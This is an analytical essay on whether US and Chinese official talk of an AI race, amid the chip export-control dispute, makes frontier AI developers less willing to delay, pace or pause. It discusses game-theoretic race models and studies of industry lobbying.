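# How official talk of an AI race between the US and China affects developers' willingness to slow down

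## The chip dispute, the two official narratives and what slowing down means

Nearly all the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China, and both governments treat the technology as a matter of national power. American officials often describe AI as a race that one country will win. Chinese officials describe American limits on chip sales as an attempt to hold their country back. Several of the companies have made safety commitments, which are public promises to test, safeguard, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. Company leaders who believe they are in a national race may find these promises harder to keep, and a public that shares this belief may be less willing to wait. It is hard to establish whether official talk causes these effects, because the rivalry would exist in some form even if officials never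 mentioned it.

The companies discussed here are frontier developers, or labs, which train the most capable models of their time. Official talk of a race is a form of framing, or presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out and others recede. Much of this talk is about chips.

### Why chips matter

Training a frontier model means adjusting many billions of numbers, step by step, until the model predicts its training data well. Each step takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can be done in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia first developed for computer games, are good at this. A developer links thousands of them and runs them for weeks or months. With more and better chips, it can train larger models, test more ideas and serve more customers.

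Very few companies can make these chips, and the specialized memory they need is in short supply, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. That scarcity gives governments leverage. Washington can stop a chip shipment more easily than it can stop Chinese engineers from reading research papers. It stops shipments through export controls, the legal limits on selling goods abroad.

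American regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the 2026 dispute, scores about 15,800.

### From the 2022 controls to the end of 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, announced the first broad controls, which required licenses to sell China advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the reasons as Chinese military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories that made the more advanced kinds of chip would face a "presumption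 of denial", meaning that BIS would refuse them by default. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the policy a landmark in US-China relations. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later BIS lowered the limits.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to the best comparable American model on tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. The company had trained the underlying model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules. Opponents of the controls took R1 as proof that they had failed. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had used chips from before the limits tightened, so the stricter controls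 had not yet been tested.

In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Its policy on sales to China changed several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. By August it had made the sales conditional on the government receiving 15 percent of the revenue, according to Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. In December, after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent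 of the proceeds.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on January 15, 2026. Officials would now judge applications for chips below 21,000 TPP case by case instead of presuming denial, provided the chips also stayed under a limit on memory speed. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that shipments of a product to China would not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory would test the chips first. Nvidia had only just shipped its first H200s to China in late August and was still forecasting no data-center revenue there, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

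Export policy changed direction again in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned under scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later. While he was out, BIS closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by frontier standards. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license as well.

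On November 17, the day after BIS made the rule public, Nvidia's interim chief executive told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the start of December 2026, American law permits licensed sales of the H200 to China, but Nvidia isn't selling any there. Its most advanced chips still cannot be sold to China, and several bills in Congress would tighten the controls.

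### Winning the race and keeping the lead

Officials have used two kinds of language throughout this history. One is victory framing, which treats AI as a race with a winner and a loser. The standard example is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, reproduces the plan's introduction in its annotated edition, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). There the administration describes "a race to achieve global dominance", compares it with the space race and presents the plan as a "roadmap to victory".

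Containment framing is about holding a rival back, chiefly by denying it chips. Three weeks before the 2022 controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He did not use the word "containment", but lawyers at the firm Covington called the new rules a "new approach to technology containment" in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022).

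Chinese officials and state media accuse the US of trying to contain China. Their answer is self-reliance, the official goal of replacing foreign technology, above all chips, with domestic supply. The state-owned newspaper China Daily (2022) responded to Sullivan's speech by accusing Washington of "weaponizing tech", and by September 2025 Beijing was telling Chinese technology giants to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

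Officials who want to win the AI race do not necessarily want to deny China chips. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, defined victory in September 2025 as having most of the world use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said in an interview summarized in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). By that definition, a sale to China can count as a gain, since it also takes revenue from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI lab Anthropic, also accepted that there is a race, but at the same event he opposed selling the chips. He called it "mortgaging our future as a country", as quoted in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*.

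Even the aim of holding China back can be used to justify selling it chips. When the administration allowed H20 chip sales to China again, its AI adviser David Sacks defended the decision partly as a way to limit Huawei's growth, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Critics doubt that sales would have this effect. The analysis in Just Security rejects the related claim that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology, and finds lasting dependence unlikely.

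The White House combines both policies in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA, 2025). It urges the export of the "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American alliance, and a few paragraphs later calls for denying computing power to adversaries. The two policies are compatible as long as it is clear who is an ally and who is an adversary. They are harder to reconcile when an adversary is also a large customer for chips one step below the best. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) promised in a single sentence to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security.

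The administration's language about winning the AI race stayed much the same from July 2025 onward, while its chip policy loosened and then tightened. Summit diplomacy, lobbying and a scandal at Nvidia fit those changes better than any shift in language does. If race talk does not determine policy even on chip sales, which are closely tied to the race, its influence on safety needs separate evidence.

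### Five things called slowing down

The calls for a slowdown that became common in 2026 can refer to several different acts, which differ in what a developer must do and in what a foreign rival stands to gain.

| Form | What the developer does | What a foreign rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Holds back a finished model for more testing or better safeguards | Some customers; little in capability |
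| Pacing | Deliberately slows capability gains without stopping development | Ground, gradually |
| Unilateral pause | Temporarily stops training or releasing more capable models, whatever rivals do | Up to the full length of the pause |
| Mutual pause | Stops only if rivals verifiably do the same | Nothing, unless it cheats |
| Accepting regulation | Complies with binding rules on testing, disclosure or release, or declines to fight them | Whatever time the rules cost, if it escapes them |

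Pacing, like a pause, can be unilateral or mutual. Delaying a release may not slow development at all, since the lab can keep using the unreleased model in its own research. Unlike voluntary restraint, US regulation also binds a company's domestic competitors, so a cautious company does not lose customers to them, but it does not bind developers in China.

Race talk should therefore affect each form of slowing down differently. "China will not wait" is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but it applies to a mutual pause only if verification fails, and it has little force against a two-week delay for testing. So a survey in which people reject a unilateral pause is weak evidence about their view of regulation, and a company that refuses to stop alone may be sincere in saying that it would stop if others did too.

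### Four routes from talk to conduct

Official framing could be connected with developers' caution in four ways, and they call for different evidence.

In the policy route, race talk helps officials pass, weaken or block rules that bind developers whatever the developers believe. The Action Plan shows signs of this. In it, the White House argues that the private sector must be free of red tape to keep American leadership, and tells agencies to look for regulations to revise or repeal. Senator Ted Cruz has likewise put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety, Axios reported. But the plan also directs a federal center to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so the same framing can accompany some kinds of oversight. Confirming this effect would require evidence that the rules would have been different without race talk, which the wording of a plan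 cannot provide.

Official talk may affect developers by changing what they expect their rivals to do. If a lab's leaders think Chinese competitors will press on regardless, stopping looks damaging and perhaps pointless. Official statements may feed that belief, though labs have better information than most officials. They probably learned more about Chinese progress from a model such as R1, which they could download and test, than from any speech. Useful evidence of the statements' influence would come from what companies write and do when the official message changes but their knowledge of Chinese competitors does not.

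The public route depends on tolerance for caution, meaning how much delay or regulation people accept when they know its possible downsides, including a rival's gain. If race talk lowers that tolerance, politicians and companies have less to fear from moving fast. This route is the easiest to test in isolation, because researchers can give different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. It is harder to show that those answers affect what developers do.

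Influence may also run the other way, with developers promoting the race framing because it helps them win contracts, lighter rules or tighter controls on foreign competitors. Officials would then be repeating industry's argument, and race talk would accompany haste without having caused it. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, but its case shows how much room companies have to influence policy. Huang lobbied for months before the relaxation of January 2026, according to Reuters. When political pressure grew in November, he presented new compliance measures as a way to "sustain America's ability to compete and lead", as quoted in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Influence can also run in both directions, as when a minister repeats a company's argument in a speech and the company then cites the speech.

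Several other pressures could produce the same haste without official talk of a race. The most obvious is commercial competition, since American labs compete mainly with one another for customers and researchers and would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Investors also expect returns on very large sums. Five major technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and ABC News cites an International Energy Agency forecast of a further 75 percent rise in 2026. Antitrust law discourages mutual slowdowns in particular, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution for restricting output, even if their motives are good. Labs also respond to changes in the models themselves. A lab may relax a safeguard because a feared ability did not appear, or delay a release because a test went badly, and either decision would look the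 same from outside regardless of what officials had been saying.

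## Formal models: how beliefs about a rival change the choice of caution

A game-theoretic model of an AI race can separate the effect of official talk from the effects of commercial pressure and technical surprises. A researcher can change only what a developer believes about its rival and calculate how much caution the developer would choose. The result is a prediction about an idealized company, but researchers can use it to identify which beliefs race talk would have to change to affect that choice.

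### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later authors have extended. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

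The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.6, there is a 40 percent chance of disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's safe success, but do not analyze it.

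The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

### A worked example with two teams

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses a safety level s, which is also the chance that its AI works. The follower values a rival's success at 1 − e, so letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. To overtake instead, the follower must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which means setting its own safety level just below s − d. It values its own success at 1, so overtaking is worth almost s − d.

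The follower therefore chooses not to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is the smaller of 1 and d/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for teams that know each other's capabilities, where d is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.6 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. The follower gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying back and no more than 0.3 by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the follower would get 0.35 by staying back but almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake and win with less caution than the leader.

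| Situation | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Enmity rises to its maximum | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The leader also believes its lead is half as long | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

In the last case, the true lead may not have changed. A leader that wrongly thinks its rival is close gives up as much safety as one whose rival really is close.

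### How race talk enters the model

Framing the race as something to be won raises e. An official who says that second place means domination by a hostile power is in effect setting e near 1. Krishnan's definition of victory as market share implies a much lower value, since a country can lose market share and still benefit from the technology. Talk of a neck-and-neck race lowers the believed value of d.

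Chip denial should raise the lead, d, but it may also raise enmity, e, if the follower takes it as a hostile act. The leader's safety depends on the ratio of d to e, so denial increases safety only if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than enmity. If controls lengthened the lead in the starting case from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

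It also matters whose enmity rises. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but the follower's choice limits the leader's caution, so only the follower's enmity affects that limit. An American lab in the lead has to consider how much its Chinese competitors would mind an American victory. In this version of the model, American speeches about winning make the lab less cautious only if they harden attitudes in China or convince the lab that it is behind or barely ahead.

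### More teams and more information

The paper's formulas also give the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will be. The results below are for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
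| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's nearest rival tends to be closer. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks. If they know everyone's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Which of these two cases is more dangerous depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much skill matters to winning.

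### What later models add or reverse

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck also affects who wins. Its model includes a measure of decisiveness, which is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both sides stay careful. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the same min(1, d/e).

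If the model includes luck, the leader might lose, so its own enmity toward its rival also makes it less careful. American victory framing can then make an American leader less careful even if attitudes in China don't change. Victory framing may also make winning seem more decisive, because it presents AI as a race with a finish line and one winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

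They also partly reverse the finding about information. In their model, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, except when decisiveness is high. A state that knows it is far behind gives up, but a state that only suspects this may still gamble. One of their examples is the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which followed an overestimate of the Soviet arsenal.

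In a further extension, the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, as they would if the company in second place also released a dangerous model. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because each side gets only some of the benefit of its own caution.

A close race is sometimes less dangerous than one in which a rival trails. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is not far behind, it gambles on the risky technology. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the follower can hope to win without gambling. Export controls would therefore create a dangerous gap if they kept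 China slightly behind and made it much more hostile, but might not if they put it far behind.

These models describe states or unspecified teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead describes three commercial labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that best served their joint interests would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. The labs would go too fast even without a foreign rival, because each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds and each wants to win a commercial prize.

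If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its competitors slow down only partway, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan presents the numbers as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the commercial contest to make racing labs put half their computing power into research, so the contest's large role is partly an assumption.

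*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that rival countries will cut safety to the lowest viable level. In its formula, a country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. The coefficient, which seems to represent hostility, has no effect on the choice of safety, because a country can't make its rival less capable by being careless itself. It would maximize its own capability whatever the coefficient was. Safety falls to the minimum because the formula leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do.

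Racing is not inevitable in models that include that cost. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) two-firm model, as summarized by Gan, high risk rules out perpetual racing, although hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### The argument that a lead buys time for safety

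In the 2013 model, a longer lead permits more safety, up to the maximum, if enmity stays the same. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, applies similar reasoning to chip controls. It calls for tighter controls and for measures against distillation, in which one lab trains its model on the outputs of another lab's model. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 with these measures.

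In the paper, Anthropic says that if Chinese labs catch up or stay close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. As evidence that such a lead is feasible, it cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but whether its argument is right does not depend on its motives.

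The less capability a leader gives up by taking precautions, the more of them it can take without losing its lead. In the 2013 model, going from no precautions to complete ones reduces capability by a full unit. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the real cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 to 2 percent, against a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If complete precautions took only a tenth of a unit in the worked example, even a leader that believed its lead was 0.15 and faced a follower at maximum enmity could take them. On these numbers, race talk would do its harm by making developers think they can't take precautions that would slow them only a little. The estimate does not cover a long unilateral pause, which could use up the whole lead.

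Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using American leverage to obtain a mutual slowdown. They wrote after the heads of several American labs had called for slower development. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", most obviously of the supply of chips.

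Anthropic expects a large, lasting lead to make China easier to engage, while Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any deal that makes such a lead permanent. In the terms of the 2013 model, a frozen gap would guarantee China no more than 1 − e, which is very little if enmity is high. A threat of denial makes refusal worse for China, but it gives China a reason to slow down only if Chinese officials believe that Washington would lift the restrictions in return.

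*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The deal can enforce itself because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards of technological preeminence are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits.

Even a long lead over China might not make an American lab more careful, because the limit on how much safety it can choose depends on its nearest rival, which may be another American company. Suppose a Chinese lab is 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.5, and a domestic competitor is 0.05 behind with enmity of 0.25. The leader could choose safety of up to 0.6 if the Chinese lab were its only rival, but the domestic competitor lowers that limit to 0.2. Doubling the lead over China would not change it. American labs could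 use their lead over China to be more careful if a law bound them all at once, since China would then be the nearest rival outside the rule. Containment is therefore a better argument for national regulation than for expecting voluntary restraint.

Critics also doubt that export controls preserve the US lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings analysis suggesting that the controls may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use scarce computing power more efficiently. Anthropic replies that finding ways to use computing power more efficiently takes many experiments, so the side with more chips will find more of them.

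Racing for a lead can also use up the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as the capability of its systems stays below the level it knows how to handle safely. Safety research raises that level, while capability research moves the systems toward it. A developer in a race moves through each stage of capability faster, so its safety researchers have less time to study each generation of systems. This objection applies to a lead gained by building faster, but it has less force against a lead gained by slowing the rival, which is what export controls are meant to do.

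### The security dilemma and the reply to it

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive step looks like aggression to another state, which responds in a way that leaves both less secure. Chip controls could have this effect. Washington means them as protection, but Beijing may respond by seeking self-reliance, which Washington may then take as proof that the controls were needed. In the model, controls meant to raise d would also raise e.

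Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that superintelligence could make this dilemma especially severe, because some people believe the first country to build it could dominate the world. A country that feared falling behind might cut safety or, in the extreme case, attack before its rival's advantage became decisive. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would add to an existing danger of war. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

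Rendall and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt the danger of a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Defenders of the controls can also cite Anthropic's point that Beijing started its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. If China was going to pursue self-reliance anyway, the controls lengthen the American lead and add little hostility.

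That reply is more convincing about chips than about AI safety. A government can want its own chip industry without planning a race to superintelligence, and the controls may still have changed how Chinese leaders think about coming second.

The security dilemma also assumes that the defensive side wants only security. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, so a Chinese official who concludes that Washington wants China to stay behind has understood him correctly. Better communication can calm a rival that has misread a defensive step, but it does not help when the two sides want incompatible things. They would then need a bargain with terms that both could check.

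### What the models leave out

Each team in these models is a single decision-maker with one goal. A real lab has investors, customers, employees and a legal department, who may disagree about what losing would mean. A company might see a Chinese success as lost revenue, while a national security official might see it as a shift in military power. Official talk could bring the company's view closer to the official's, but enmity in the models is an assumed value, with no account of where it comes from.

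Most of the models also treat safety purely as a cost. A lab may gain customers by being reliable, so some precautions could help it compete. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists two further simplifications in its model: it has only two identical players, and they learn about safety at a fixed rate, however much they spend on it.

The assumption that the race has an end is also questionable. Anthropic wants a long American lead, yet it says the word "race" gives a false impression that one side will conclusively win. If a lab in second place can still sell its models and catch up later, labs have less to lose from falling behind and are under less pressure to cut corners on safety.

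The worked example assumes that rivals know each other's capabilities, but labs keep their strongest models private for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by making a firm's internal capabilities visible only after a deployment lag. During the lag, labs must guess how far ahead they are, so claims about a rival's progress can influence them more.

Nobody has measured enmity or the believed lead inside a real lab before or after a speech about winning, so we cannot use the models to estimate how much, if at all, official talk changes these beliefs. Nor can we use them to distinguish sincere fear of a rival from a convenient excuse, because a lab that wanted to move fast for commercial reasons could cite high enmity and a small lead and make the same choices.

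## Studies of political language: who speaks of a race, and for what

Political language is one possible source of the hostility that the formal models assume. Researchers who study it read speeches, testimony, lobbying papers and policy documents to see who describes AI as a race and what they want. Several conclude that technology companies promoted the story of a race with China because it served their interests. Defenders of the language answer that officials are describing a real competition.

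### The first warnings

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to ask whether talk of an AI race could itself do harm. They wrote the paper in November 2017, a few months after the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. They considered the risks of both a race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and asked how researchers could describe AI in ways that encouraged collaboration.

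The paper argues about what might happen and does not draw on a sample of speeches. It also accepts that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for scarce researchers and states were announcing ambitious goals.

Ó hÉigeartaigh takes a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He calls the race toward a decisive strategic advantage a fiction and warns that the idea could become self-fulfilling. In such a race, the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would gain lasting dominance. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case. According to the passage, a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger forms of the narrative come almost entirely from the West, and the real race to AGI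 is mostly among American companies.

Texts can show who uses race language, but they are weaker evidence about whether China is racing toward AGI, which also depends on what its government funds and builds.

### What companies asked for

The most detailed history of the narrative is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which covers technology firms and race talk from 2017 to 2025. One of its authors drew on it for a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article cites newspaper advertisements, essays, congressional testimony, lobbying papers and press reports of private meetings. The author picked these as examples and did not count how often companies made other arguments. The examples show that companies used the China argument repeatedly, but not that they relied on it more than on warnings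 about cost or jobs.

In an early example from 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up, according to Transformer. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one of the few examples for which a listener's reaction is known.

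Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), used competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018. He was testifying to senators after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Congress passed no general privacy law in the next two years, but it hadn't passed one in the years before his testimony either.

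Defense contractors cited competition from China when they asked for more government spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon raised its request for AI funding from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Pentagon might have wanted the technology anyway.

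Companies were not alone in talking this way. The Intercept (2019) quoted a business school professor and a think-tank analyst who feared that China was outspending the United States, and Pete Buttigieg, then a Democratic presidential candidate, who warned in a debate that China could soon "run circles around us in artificial intelligence". Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials from research centers, one of whom had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded some of the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder. Containment framing therefore came partly from people who feared AI itself, and not only from those selling it.

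The best-known state-level campaign came in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged residents to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was. Little in his veto message suggests that the warning about China influenced him.

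The most quoted document in this literature is OpenAI's March 2025 response to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster data-center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI also warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

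The count means little without a comparison. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, and none of these studies counted how often universities, unions or other companies mentioned China. OpenAI was also writing to an administration that already agreed with it. Two months earlier, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts, Trump had dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". The finished plan did favor faster construction and more government purchases of AI. The administration may have taken these ideas from OpenAI, or OpenAI may have asked for what it expected to get.

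Companies then paid to promote the argument. In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs for state politics, and a group it funded, the American Edge Project, ran advertisements about the race with China.

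Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterm elections, a poor result for the AI industry, at least nationally. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) describes the results as anti-AI and reports that the White House then called off the panel, which included Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Voters had many other concerns, so the election is a weak test of the China argument.

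A better test came in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, and it was one of the largest favors the industry had requested on those grounds. Senators were hearing constantly about the race, but they voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

### What senators heard

Researchers can study hearings more systematically than lobbying because Congress publishes complete recordings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined all six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed the beliefs that AI will bring tremendous benefits,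 that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

The chief executive of DeepMedia, which detects faked media, warned senators against the "Chinese model approach" to regulation. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, talked about preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

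Leach concludes that industry representatives laid out these ideas and senators took them up, but the order of the examples does not support this. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while the Nvidia and DeepMedia witnesses appeared at the third and fifth. Senator Cory Booker also said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, an image Dally used later. Industry may still have been the source, since OpenAI and IBM testified at that first hearing and companies could have reached senators privately before it, but senators may equally have already held the ideas.

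The method also made Leach's conclusion more likely. The coding focused on themes based on industry's view of the public interest or older visions of technological progress. The paper gives representative quotations but does not report how common each theme was.

In one of the quotations, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules. He was describing commercial pressure and did not mention China in that passage.

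### Safety rules as a sacrifice

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, focuses more on whether the China argument is sound than on who uses it. Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He quotes executive orders, speeches, company submissions and statements from Congress to show that the view is widespread, but he selected them to illustrate the argument, so they do not show how many officials accept it.

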